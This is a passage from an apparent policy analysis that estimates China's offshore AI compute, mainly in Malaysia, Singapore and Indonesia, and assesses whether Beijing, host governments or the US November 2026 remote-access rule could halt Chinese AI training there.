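ChinaTalk published a similar estimate in April 2026, with a median of 1.03 million H100e and a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. Its analyst, Aqib Zakaria, who called remote access "the mother of all uncertainties", assigned a range of possible sizes to each known or reported project. The largest was a ByteDance and Oracle cluster in Johor. The others included projects by Tencent and Alibaba, and data centres in America, Europe and the rest of Asia. He added a multiplier to account for undiscovered projects. He then ran a simulation that drew a value at random from each range,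 repeated the calculation many times and reported the distribution of the totals. This method shows how the uncertainties combine, but it cannot correct a range that is wrong.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives the widest range, from 670,000 to about 9 million H100e. The lower bound is based on rentals that journalists had reported. For the upper bound, King started with the roughly 20 million H100e of AI chips that American companies sold from 2022 to 2025. She removed sales to China and to companies that do not offer cloud services, which left about 16 million. She then subtracted the machines used by leading US laboratories, which left 11 million, and a closer look at the remaining buyers reduced that to about 9 million.

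The real figure is very unlikely to be as high as the upper bound, which would require Chinese firms to rent all the commercially available capacity. King thinks it is probably near 670,000 if the press reports are accurate.

In November 2026, ChinaTalk used a new model to estimate that remote access accounted for roughly a fifth of China's compute. It put the rented compute suitable for training the most advanced AI models at about 1.2 million H100 equivalents.

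| Estimate | Offshore compute (H100e) | Share of China's compute |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 1.03 million (600,000 to 1.8 million) | About 37% |
| King, May 2026 | 670,000 to 9 million, probably near the bottom | At least 27%, using ChinaTalk's April figure for the mainland |
| IFP, October 2026 | About 1 million in 2026 | 24% |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | About 1.2 million | About a fifth |

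Estimates of the share differ mostly because estimates of the total differ. ChinaTalk's April estimate implied about 1.8 million H100e on the mainland. IFP's figures imply about 3.5 million there in 2026, and ChinaTalk's November figures imply nearly 5 million. Part of the increase is real, because Chinese companies made and imported more chips during the year, but a difference this large probably also reflects changes in how the analysts counted. Earlier calculations based on 1.8 million may therefore overstate how much any one domestic cluster matters today.

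The estimates of offshore compute agree more closely, though they draw on many of the same news reports. In a ChinaTalk article, Nick Corvino separately estimated how much compute China would need to train and run its models, and got the same total as Zakaria, 2.8 million H100e. But his estimate relied heavily on guesswork, and it does not show how much of the compute is abroad.

ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI data, estimates that newly built capacity at sites in Johor and on the Indonesian island of Batam whose tenants are probably Chinese came to about 700,000 H100e between January and October 2026. If the total pool abroad had reached 1.2 million by November, these additions would make up more than half of it. The pool would then have been only about 500,000 at the start of the year, so the April estimate of 1.03 million was probably somewhat early or too high.

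Power capacity is also consistent with an estimate of this size. The research firm SemiAnalysis predicted that overseas leasing by China's largest cloud companies would double to nearly 4 gigawatts by 2029, implying that they now lease about 2 gigawatts. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, that could power 1.4 million H100e, and more with newer chips. But some of the leased space is empty or holds ordinary servers.

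The rented chips matter more for training than their share of the total suggests. Chinese developers seem able to use them for large training runs, although Zakaria thought in April that the communication delay would probably prevent this. The chips in a run all sit at one site, so their distance from Beijing affects only the data and commands sent at longer intervals. ChinaTalk's November analysis notes that rented chips sit in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones, and estimates that they provide a third of the compute China can use to train the most advanced models.

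Analysts' estimates could still be too low or too high. Analysts are likely to miss small hourly rentals and work hidden behind intermediaries. They may also count machines that have little to do with developing AI models, such as those that choose which videos TikTok users see. A ban on training would not affect those machines, but a ban on running any AI might.

### Which developers depend on it

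ByteDance is probably the largest Chinese user of computing abroad. DayOne, which runs the two biggest Johor sites with likely Chinese tenants, earns 69% of its revenue from one "global technology company with a leading short-form video platform". ChinaTalk thinks this is ByteDance, and few other companies fit the description. ByteDance has also long rented from American companies. An analyst quoted in ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls* named it a top customer of Oracle and Google before the Johor boom reached its present size.

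The Wall Street Journal reported in 2026 that ByteDance also planned to use about 36,000 B200s (about 90,000 H100e) in Malaysia through Aolani Cloud, a Singapore company. According to AInauten's summary of the Journal's report, the hardware would cost more than $2.5 billion, and Aolani buys it directly from Nvidia. Aolani would own the machines, but ByteDance alone had effectively ordered them. US rules at the time allowed Aolani to buy them but not ByteDance.

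Fifteen Chinese banks pledged $18.9 billion, or 64%, of a loan to ByteDance for data centres in Southeast Asia, according to Natixis. Those figures imply a total loan of about $29.5 billion. The Chinese state owns most of the country's largest banks, so Beijing could probably learn a lot about the sites, including their locations and costs, from the lenders' files.

Alibaba rents space in foreign-owned data centres as well as using its own. Jacobs, in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*, summarises a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance run parts of the training for their newest models in data centres in Singapore and Malaysia. Non-Chinese operators own these centres. The Carnegie Endowment says the two companies seem to have relied mainly on chips in Southeast Asia to train their most advanced models. If so, even a fully effective halt to AI training inside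 China could leave the country's most advanced training runs going.

Tencent has tried to catch up, with less success. In early October 2026 it signed a five-year, $7 billion contract with Oracle for capacity equal to 100,000 modern AI chips, or about $1.60 per chip per hour, and agreed to pay 30% in advance. The companies cancelled the deal within weeks without giving a reason. ChinaTalk links the cancellation to concerns among US officials, while iG cites press reports of pressure from both Washington and Beijing. If Beijing intervened, it was able to stop a very large lease before the work began, but the reports do not show which government's pressure mattered more.

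The evidence on Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, is weaker. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) mentions accusations that Moonshot trained partly on restricted American chips in third countries such as Thailand. China's embassy called the accusations entirely unfounded. The accusations do not establish whether any of Moonshot's training took place abroad, or how much.

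Smaller developers probably depend on foreign chips. According to ChinaTalk, former OpenAI employee Will DePue found signs that four Chinese laboratories had used Nvidia's Blackwell chips for six leading models. Chinese companies can obtain Blackwells only by renting or smuggling them, and his analysis does not distinguish between the two. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* says that developers at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 repeatedly described Huawei's chips as about two generations behind the leaders. It concludes that training of the most advanced models still relies largely on Blackwell-class hardware "accessed through offshore partners".

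DeepSeek is the main exception to the practice of training abroad. It had accumulated enough Nvidia chips before the latest US bans to keep training in China, according to Jacobs, and Huawei has sent engineers to its headquarters to help it use Huawei's chips. A halt order from Beijing would therefore affect DeepSeek's training more directly than ByteDance's, though DeepSeek could later rent machines abroad.

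### Where the machines are

Three Johor data centres (DayOne's Nusajaya and Kempas, and Bridge Data Centres' MY06) hold about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. Epoch's data overrepresent big sites, which are easier to spot, so the true share is probably lower. Still, these three may hold most of the machines abroad that Chinese developers could use for their largest training runs.

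Johor is across a narrow strait from Singapore and has cheaper land and power. EqualOcean's *How Malaysia Became Southeast Asia’s “Computing Power Hub”* puts industrial electricity at about $0.135 per kilowatt-hour in Malaysia and $0.239 in Singapore. At those prices, a site that draws 100 megawatts all year would pay about $91 million less for electricity in Malaysia. In March and April 2025 alone, Malaysia imported $3.4 billion of AI chips and other processors from Taiwan, more than in all of 2024, according to Huang and Lin.

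Singapore has an estimated 1.6 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in more than 70 facilities, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions*. Natixis links only about 15% of that capacity to China. Singapore matters at least as much as a place to sign contracts and set up subsidiaries as it does for its data centres. Asia Times reports that about a fifth of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2026, roughly $43 billion, came from Singapore, but buyers there install many of the chips elsewhere.

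Most of Indonesia's known share is at an Oracle site on Batam, an island a short ferry ride from Singapore. The Jakarta Post's *Rewriting ASEAN’s AI order after the Nvidia scandal* (2026) describes Batam as a long-standing industrial partner of Singapore. In Thailand, as in Malaysia, Natixis links more than 45% of live data-centre capacity to China. This percentage covers all kinds of computing and counts Chinese owners as well as tenants, so it does not show that Thailand has nearly as many AI chips as Malaysia. Caixin Global's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026) reports that Chinese cloud companies and data-centre operators are expanding in all three countries.

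Natixis links 32% of live capacity in Southeast Asia's four main markets to China. Outside analysts cannot identify the tenants of another 31%. If all of those tenants were Chinese, the figure would rise to 63%.

Outside the region, Tencent has its Japanese contract and ByteDance has data centres in Finland. Chinese companies may also rent machines in the United States, where the November 2026 rule does not currently cover them, but little is known about this. Carnegie thinks they prefer third countries to the United States because American agencies can collect intelligence more easily there. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong are also outside the mainland, but they are not yet running. Installing them there would increase the offshore pool by half.

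### Why the work moved

Chinese developers use computing power abroad mainly because of American export controls. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, says that Southeast Asia offers Chinese firms computing power built on the latest US chips, which is increasingly hard to find in China. Sources told the Financial Times that a steady shift abroad began in April 2025, when Washington restricted sales of the H20 chip. People in the industry told Huang and Lin that smuggling was also becoming harder. Renting abroad let developers use better chips without breaking US law, and an operator in Singapore called it "an obvious choice".

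Beijing also gave companies a reason to move computing abroad when it told them to avoid foreign chips in China. Lee's *Chinese AI giants bypass US chip curbs with Southeast Asian compute hubs* lists both these orders and the US controls as causes of the move. The orders did not stop companies from renting the same chips in Johor. Some firms would have built abroad anyway, because TikTok and Alibaba Cloud have many customers there.

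Beijing seems to have accepted most of this offshore computing, in keeping with its 2023 call for firms to build overseas. MIIT's think tank, CAICT, also follows the market, and its *Analysis Report on Computing Power Center Service Providers in Southeast Asia* (2026) calls computing power "a strategic high ground in global industrial competition". Most of the secrecy in the Malaysian case was aimed at Nvidia's auditors and Malaysian customs. Chinese developers have so far had little reason to hide their foreign leases from their own government, so Beijing could probably get a fairly complete list if it asked the largest firms for one before a halt.

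## Who could switch off Chinese computing abroad?

The data centre's operator, the local power company or the Malaysian government could stop a Chinese training run in Johor by shutting off the machines, and the developer renting them could end the job itself. Chinese officials can't enter the building, but they can order a parent company in Beijing to end the job, and for the largest developers that would probably be enough. Such an order would work less well on a company whose founder has left China, and Beijing would need foreign help to check that the job had ended. Since November 2026 the United States has also claimed power over the operators through the American chips they depend on.

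### An order's path from Beijing to Johor

In the earlier example, a Chinese developer's Singapore subsidiary rents 5,000 GPUs from a Malaysian company. Suppose the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned the parent firm's executives and told them to stop all training. The Cybersecurity Law covers only networks in mainland China, so the CAC would rely on its power over the company, which needs the regulator's goodwill to do business at home. The first delay could come if the company's lawyers asked whether "all training" includes servers in another country, but an order that named foreign machines would remove that excuse.

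The parent firm then tells its engineers to stop the job, which is the most direct way to halt it and doesn't involve the operator. Under a long lease, the tenant's engineers normally hold the login credentials, and many of them work in China. They can save the model's state and end the job within minutes, and nobody in Malaysia has to agree or even know.

If only staff in Singapore can log in, the parent has to instruct the subsidiary. Directors of a Singapore company owe their legal duties to that company, so they might ask for written instructions and for advice on whether stopping would harm the company. A parent that owns all the shares can replace directors who refuse, but that could take days. The Chinese developer that Huang and Lin described had made it harder to give such instructions, because an order would have had to pass through its offshore holding company before the Malaysian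 directors were legally bound to heed it.

The operator would probably power down the servers if its customer asked, but a letter from a Chinese ministry has no legal force in Malaysia. An operator that cut off a paying tenant because of such a letter could be sued.

Stopping the job does not end the lease, so the developer would keep paying for idle machines. At $1.60 per chip-hour, the price in Tencent's cancelled contract with Oracle, 5,000 chips would cost about $5.8 million a month. A large company could afford that for a short halt, but a small one might be tempted to let another firm use the servers, which would put them back in use under that firm's name.

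Beijing would also struggle to confirm that the work had stopped. Regulators could watch the company's engineers in Beijing end the job and demand its bills and usage logs, but these checks would not reveal a second account opened through a reseller. The operator could supply independent evidence, such as the servers' power use, but has no duty to give it to China.

### Beijing's hold on companies and their staff

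Beijing can best control Chinese computing abroad through its authority over parent firms. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent probably account for most of the compute that Chinese developers rent abroad, and they have most of their employees and much of their revenue in China. Their executives would have little reason to risk the whole company to protect a training run in Malaysia.

Beijing can also restrict staff travel. Article 12 of China's Exit and Entry Administration Law allows the authorities to stop a citizen from leaving if they decide the person might endanger national security or interests. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The reported handover of passports at DeepSeek was a stricter measure. There is no public count of the specialists affected by such limits.

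During a halt, travel limits would keep engineers from flying abroad to continue their work on site, as the four engineers with hard drives in their suitcases did in 2025. The limits would not affect engineers who already live in Singapore or Kuala Lumpur. Strict limits might also persuade some specialists to move abroad before officials ask for their passports.

China's data-export rules work mostly before a training run begins. A company needs a security assessment from the CAC before it can send abroad personal information about very large numbers of people or "important data", which is defined by the harm it could do to national security or the public. Much of the text and code used to train language models comes from public websites and may fall outside both categories. Once the data has left China, officials can punish the company that sent it, but they cannot bring it back. The draft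 controls on exporting advanced models would require a licence for some overseas deployments but would have the same limitation.

Beijing could also order the state telecom carriers to cut the connections between Chinese companies and their foreign data centres. If they did this during a training run, the run would continue, and the engineers who could have stopped it would be locked out. Cutting the connection would be more useful after a run had ended, to stop staff in China from starting another.

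Outbound investment rules, including the State Council's new 2026 regulations, give officials influence over money leaving the country. Under older rules, which the NDRC put into effect in March 2018, companies must get approval for sensitive investments abroad and register many others, including those they make through foreign subsidiaries they control. These rules suit a company that wants to build a data centre in Johor but are a poor fit for one that leases servers, because a lease gives it no ownership or control of a foreign business. Approval also comes at the start of a project, so refusing it would prevent future capacity but would not switch off anything already running.

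Beijing has some leverage over projects already under way, such as ByteDance's data centres in Southeast Asia, because it could tell Chinese banks to withhold any money they had not yet paid out. That would hurt unfinished sites most, since a completed data centre could run for months before a dispute with its lenders affected the machines.

### Manus, and the founder who has left

Manus, a company that makes AI agents, is the best-known test of Beijing's power over developers who leave. Its Chinese founders moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, and that December Meta agreed to buy it for a reported $2 billion or more. China's commerce ministry opened a review in January 2026. In March the Financial Times reported that the authorities were preventing two of the founders from leaving China, where they had gone to meet officials. In April the NDRC prohibited the purchase and told the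 parties to undo it.

The case shows that moving a headquarters to Singapore does not put a company beyond Beijing's reach. The company's founders were Chinese citizens, and its early work was done in China. Meta also had a reason to cooperate, because Chinese advertisers supply roughly a tenth of its revenue, and a buyer with no business in China might have resisted.

But Manus is a weak precedent for halting computing abroad. Beijing took about four months to reverse the deal, and a developer could finish training a model in that time. The order concerned who owned the company, not whether its servers ran. The reported travel ban also depended on the founders choosing to enter China, and other founders might now stay in Singapore.

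The table compares a developer with its headquarters in Beijing with a founder who has moved both company and home to Singapore.

| Lever | Developer based in Beijing | Founder now based in Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Orders to the company | Strong and quick | Weak, unless it keeps a Chinese branch |
| Travel limits | Strong for staff in China | Only if the founder visits, or for staff still in China |
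| Data-export rules | Useful before the data leaves | Only for data still in China |
| Outbound-investment rules | Strong for new sites, weak for leases | Weak if the money was raised abroad |
| Control over company sales and technology transfers | Strong | Sometimes effective, as with Manus, but slow |
| Pressure through relatives, property and passports | Rarely needed | Possibly strong, depending on the person |

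The last lever, pressure on the founder, would depend on how much the founder still had in China. A founder who has parents in Hangzhou and must renew a passport at a Chinese embassy has much more reason to respond to Beijing than one who has changed nationality and moved the family abroad. Beijing could reach the first founder within hours, but it would be making a request backed by a threat, and the founder could take time to decide.

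Founders like these probably control only a small part of the offshore compute today, since the large companies rent most of it. They would matter more if a halt lasted, because a long ban on training in China would give other developers a reason to follow them.

### What the host governments can do

The government of a data centre's host country has the powers that Beijing lacks. Its police can enter the building, its regulators can threaten the operator's permits, and it can have the electricity cut off. Malaysia matters most because of the three big sites in Johor.

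Malaysia has shown that it can act quickly against named companies. On 24 November 2026 the United States blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud firm accused of diverting chips to China, and six related companies. *Sudden chill amid a boom* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that by the next day Malaysia's trade ministry had said its investment agency would tell data-centre operators not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them services. The ministry said Malaysia would not let others use the country to get around export controls, and promised action against anyone who had broken the law.

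A similar notice could deliver a halt order to every operator in the country within a day. But this one covered seven companies, and it is not yet known whether operators have cut them off. A notice against ByteDance or Alibaba would affect some of Malaysia's largest data-centre tenants. The ministry was also responding to Washington, which, unlike Beijing, can deny Malaysian companies the Nvidia chips they need.

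The Malaysian government is also learning more about what is in the country's data centres. In July 2025 it began requiring a permit to export or tranship high-performance American AI chips. In November 2026 the trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose the GPUs they import and the power they use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If the government carries this out, it will know where the chips are and whether they are busy, but it will still need the operators to say who is using them.

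Malaysia would have a lot to lose from a long halt. Mustaffa reports that data centres and cloud computing made up 123.5 billion ringgit, or 35.2%, of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. The United States was the largest foreign investor across all industries, with about 60 billion ringgit, while China and Singapore each contributed about 38 billion. A Malaysian minister would therefore find it hard to refuse Washington or offend Beijing, and would find it much easier to accept a request from both than a request from one that the other opposed.

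Singapore's authorities have more power over contracts and companies than over machines, since many of the chips that Singapore firms buy end up outside Singapore. Prosecutions like the one over Aperia's servers depend on a breach of Singapore's own law, such as lying to a supplier. A Singapore subsidiary that kept training models after Beijing told it to stop would not obviously have broken Singapore law.

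### The American rule of November 2026

The United States has claimed more authority than any host government over what Chinese customers do on rented machines. On 19 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put into effect an interim final rule, which is binding immediately, though the agency can still change it after public comment. According to the summary in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from China and other restricted countries from training advanced models on American chips in overseas data centres.

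#### The threshold

BIS now requires a licence from anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States if they know that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in those countries. A chip's TPP is roughly its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. An H100's TPP is about 15,800 (990 × 16), so roughly 760 of them reach the limit.

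VOA, the US government's broadcaster, puts the limit at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, while The Vanguard USA puts it at about 750 H100s or H200s. The numbers are consistent because a newer B200 has more than twice the total processing performance (TPP) of an H100.

The limit is low compared with known Chinese leases. Tencent's contract in Japan is about 45 times as large. But 750 chips are still useful. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model, or about two months on its own cluster. The same training would have taken about five months on 750 chips of the same speed.

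BIS adds up the access an operator gives a customer across "linked data centers", meaning sites that share computing work as a single system, so the operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading the work over several buildings. BIS also counts access through intermediaries, as the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a licence is also necessary when someone uses the remote access to train models for Chinese entities. A Singapore start-up that trains a model for a company in Shenzhen could therefore leave its data-centre operator needing a licence.

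#### Five named countries

Under a separate requirement, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. The requirement applies whatever the buyer plans to do with the chips, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the supplier reports the sale. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries under the rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence, except in transactions among preapproved companies.

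The American exemption does not cover renting out the chips. Oracle, for example, could send chips to its site on the Indonesian island of Batam without the country licence, but it would still need permission to provide a Chinese customer with more than 12 million TPP there. Tencent's Japanese computing provider is subject to the same requirement, even though Japan is not one of the five countries.

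#### Machines already in use

The rule also covers chips that arrived before it took effect. BIS treats a change from permitted to restricted use as a new transfer, so an operator that starts renting installed chips to a Chinese company above the limit must apply for a licence itself. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days to get one. According to VOA, BIS set their deadline at 17 February 2027 in guidance on 1 December, and it will decide each case separately.

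Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) quotes the penalty for missing the deadline as "future export restrictions", which will not shut down machines an operator already has. The penalty should worry a company like DayOne, which needs a steady supply of new chips to grow. It is a weaker threat to an investment fund that bought a few hundred servers once and only wants to rent them out, though such a fund may still need American spare parts and software.

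BIS's legal authority is also in doubt. For years the agency advised that selling computing time was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no equipment or software. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, points out that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. The paper adds that the rule does not identify which existing prohibition the 90-day licences would lift. A foreign operator might therefore keep its Chinese customers and contest the rule.

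The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says some of these rentals were already illegal under a 2023 ban on exporting advanced chips "for" a Chinese company. It now applies that ban to data centres where a Chinese customer remotely uses more than half of the compute. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) objects that the 2023 rule never expressly mentioned rented compute. In May, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) had also told legitimate data-centre operators that its clarification of the ban did not require them to stop using their chips. Operators who relied on that guidance now have to decide whether to report themselves.

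Washington has more influence over governments than over any single operator. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that the consequences could include import restrictions, tighter chip licensing and blacklisting the people involved. For a country with as many planned data centres as Malaysia, losing access to Nvidia's chips would be far more expensive than losing one Chinese tenant.

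### Megaspeed and the first effects

The US Commerce Department applied this pressure to Megaspeed by putting it on the Entity List, which means suppliers generally need a US licence to sell it controlled goods. The seven listed companies are in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Mustaffa reports that the department cited a "significant risk" that the three listed under Malaysia would help divert advanced hardware. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

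The listing itself doesn't remove any GPUs from Megaspeed's sites. Malaysia's notice could have a faster effect on any GPUs in Malaysian buildings, because the servers stop if the landlord cuts off power and cooling. Together, the two governments took about a day to tell the owners of foreign data centres to drop a customer, which Beijing could not do alone.

They did so only after a long argument in Washington. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Treasury, State and War departments and the US trade representative had wanted for months to list Megaspeed, but that Commerce controlled the decision. President Trump described "two different views" and called both acceptable, according to VOA. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release for the remote-access rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury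 and the National Security Council with writing the rule, which is unusual for a Commerce agency to announce. Because the rule has so little support in the department that enforces it, it could change after the next negotiation with Beijing.

The new restrictions already seem to be affecting Chinese developers. Zhipu, a Beijing developer, expected to release its GLM-5.5 model in November, but a source told Reuters that the restrictions could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that if the company lost all its foreign compute, the gap between major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year. This suggests that Moonshot uses a lot of foreign compute, although it does not establish whether the earlier accusations about restricted chips are true.

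Some of the delay may come from American companies' efforts to stop Chinese developers from using the outputs of American models to improve their own, a practice called distillation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that those efforts would affect smaller updates sooner, while the limits on remote access would have a major impact on the large training runs behind new flagship models. It is too early to separate the two effects, since the rule had been in force for only a week when Reuters reported Zhipu's delay.

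The damage will vary by developer. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, thinks Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres than developers that train on a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese chips do. Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its Ascend processors. Triolo calls 2027 a critical year for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs.

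In Malaysia, lenders and investors have become more careful. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) warns lenders that licensing problems could reduce a data centre's income and its equipment's value as loan collateral. A property consultant told Mustaffa that projects relying heavily on Chinese customers might struggle to find funding. A former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project said that up to half of the contracted future capacity in Southeast Asia "may not happen". He is one anonymous source, and operators often reserve more electricity than they expect to use, so cancelled contracts would not mean an equal loss of working chips.

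China's foreign ministry has condemned the rule. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" and of breaking understandings between the two countries, and he promised "necessary measures". He objected to American interference in China's trade with third countries, so it would be awkward for Beijing to ask later for the same kind of interference to enforce a halt.

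### Fewer machines, better-hidden customers

The American rule could make a Chinese halt order easier to enforce by leaving fewer machines abroad. If BIS refuses most of the licences, ByteDance and Alibaba will have to give up leases or find ways to train at home. Work that returns to China will be within reach of the CAC, the police and the grid companies. Beijing could ease the move by releasing the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, which would again put the chips under its direct control.

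But the rule also gives developers and operators a stronger reason to hide who the customer is. Before November 2026 a Chinese company could usually rent in its own name without breaking American rules, at least as most people understood them. Now the same contract may need a licence that BIS can refuse. There are several obvious ways around it:

- A developer could rent just under the limit from several unconnected operators. The pieces would be too scattered for one large training run but good enough for experiments and for serving users.
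- It could put a local company between itself and the operator. BIS covers this in principle, and a customer's refusal to give enough information counts as a warning sign, but a false answer may pass.
- It could claim to be running a recommender system, software that ranks products or videos for users. BIS exempts these if the data centre does nothing else for the Chinese customer above the limit and the supplier reports the arrangement. An operator that cannot see its tenant's work would find it hard to tell when the tenant switched to training a language model.
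- Its founders could move to Singapore and start a company with no Chinese parent. The rule turns on where companies have their headquarters and who owns them, so a genuinely independent firm may fall outside it, just as it falls outside Beijing's direct authority.

The rule could increase or reduce hidden compute, depending on how much renting it ends and how much of the remainder is concealed. Suppose Chinese developers use 1.2 million H100e abroad and intermediaries conceal the real customer for 10% of it, or 120,000 H100e. If the rule ended 70% of the rentals but the concealed share of the remainder rose to 30%, 108,000 H100e would still be hidden. If that share rose above a third, there would be more hidden compute than before, even though most of the rentals had ended. These percentages are illustrative, since nobody has measured concealment.

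A customer hidden from Washington may be visible to Beijing. The developer in Huang and Lin's account used a Malaysian company to conceal its identity, but the parent firm knew what it was renting. The CAC's order would still work on a company like that.

Concealment makes computing abroad harder to shut down when it changes who controls the login. If a reseller in Kuala Lumpur holds the account and runs jobs for several clients, the parent firm must ask the reseller to stop its jobs. The reseller may fear that answering will expose it to American penalties. Executives in Beijing might also leave such leases off a list they gave their own government if they thought it could leak.

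On balance, the rule probably helps Beijing in the short run. The largest training runs need thousands of connected chips at one site, which are hard to hide from an operator that has to investigate its tenants. Smaller jobs are more likely to stay abroad in secret.

### Would Beijing need foreign help?

Beijing could stop most large offshore training runs on its own if the big companies obeyed. It would need help if the person in control had left China, if a company secretly disobeyed, or if another government wanted proof that the machines had stopped. Proof would matter a great deal if the halt were part of a bargain with the United States, because Washington would be unlikely to accept ByteDance's word about a cluster in Johor.

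The two governments would have different records to compare. Beijing can ask parent firms what they rent, while American officials can learn from suppliers and operators who their customers are. BIS now expects exporters to keep records of a data centre's customer checks, including whether a customer is ultimately Chinese-owned. A lease that appeared only in the American records might belong to a developer hiding work from Chinese regulators, while one that appeared only in the Chinese records might have broken US rules.

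Beijing would hesitate to hand over its list for that reason. The list could expose Chinese companies and their foreign partners to penalties, and help Washington shut down the same leases after the halt ended. American officials could promise not to punish anyone for what the list revealed, but a later administration might not honor that promise. A neutral host government could compare the lists instead and report only the mismatches, although Malaysia may not seem neutral to Beijing after its notice on the seven blacklisted companies.

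Washington would probably be glad to help stop Chinese training, which it is already trying to limit. But Beijing could find that help hard to accept, because if Chinese developers stopped everywhere while American ones carried on, it would have asked its rival to help widen the American lead. A joint request to Malaysia is much more plausible if both countries are halting training at the same time.

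No such arrangement is publicly known. In September 2026 the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They committed to talk, but announced no procedure for stopping work in third countries or sharing customer lists. They could use the incident channel to send an urgent request, but someone would still have to decide which operator to call and under what law.

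The BIS rule took effect on the day that Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen, so rented compute is already part of the dispute between the two leaders. They could instead cooperate on it, for example by having BIS make each new licence conditional on the operator suspending a Chinese tenant's work if both governments ask. BIS could add this condition because it reviews licences case by case. The condition would cover only operators that applied for a licence, and those most willing to hide a customer are the least likely to apply.

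## How much computing could continue after a halt order, and what could it do?

Any AI computing that continued after a halt order would run on chips China bought legally or made itself, on smuggled chips, or on chips Chinese developers rent abroad. The residual compute in each pool is the pool's size multiplied by the share Beijing fails to stop. The calculation below is an illustration, not a forecast, because nobody has measured how much of any pool Beijing could stop.

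### Three pools and three cases

Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 imply that mainland China had about 1.2 million H100e of legal and domestic compute and 660,000 of smuggled compute, or 1.86 million in total. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated that machines abroad would supply 24% of China's compute, according to iG. If the mainland compute is the other 76%, the machines abroad add about 590,000 H100e, for a total of 2.45 million.

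These inputs do not match exactly. The mainland figures are for the end of 2025, while IFP's 24% is for the end of 2026 and is a share of a much larger total. The definitions may also differ. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* measures chips by their peak speed on 8-bit numbers and groups them by owner, while IFP's share covers machines that Chinese firms use but often do not own. Peak speed can also overstate the performance of Chinese chips; Epoch AI cautions that Huawei's ratings may not reflect real performance.

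The table shows how much compute would keep running in three cases, with the share stopped in brackets.

| Pool | Size (H100e) | Strong control | Middle case | Weak control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal or domestic | 1.2 million | 12,000 (99%) | 60,000 (95%) | 120,000 (90%) |
| Smuggled | 660,000 | 33,000 (95%) | 198,000 (70%) | 330,000 (50%) |
| Offshore | 590,000 | 30,000 (95%) | 118,000 (80%) | 295,000 (50%) |
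| Total still running | 2.45 million | 75,000, or 3% | 376,000, or 15% | 745,000, or 30% |

The shares for smuggled chips are based roughly on the earlier estimates that between a fifth and nearly half of smuggled compute is unregistered. If every unregistered chip kept running and Beijing stopped 95% of the rest, it would stop 76% of smuggled compute under the low estimate and 50% under the high one.

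The estimates assume Beijing would stop a larger share of legal AI chips than it stopped of cryptocurrency mining, the closest precedent. The 2021 mining ban stopped only about four-fifths of the industry at first. Legal AI compute should be easier to stop because a few large firms hold much of it. If Beijing did no better than it did with mining, the compute still running under weak control would rise to about 865,000 H100e, or 35%.

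Newer figures change the amounts much more than the percentages. ServerNews reports that IFP put China's total at 4.6 million H100e in 2026, so a 24% share would make the offshore pool about 1.1 million. Nobody has published a smuggling total for 2026. If smuggled compute has reached 1 million H100e, that leaves about 2.5 million in the legal pool. If the same shares were stopped, 130,000, 645,000 or 1.3 million H100e would keep running, which is 3%, 14% or 28% of the total.

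An official Chinese count gives a similar figure for the legal pool. 24 часа's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026) reports that China had 2,592 EFLOPS of AI compute at the end of September 2026, 146% more than a year earlier. That equals about 2.6 million H100e if officials measured it at 16-bit precision. The figures agree only roughly, because the official count may include some smuggled chips and omit some legal ones.

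### Which assumption matters most?

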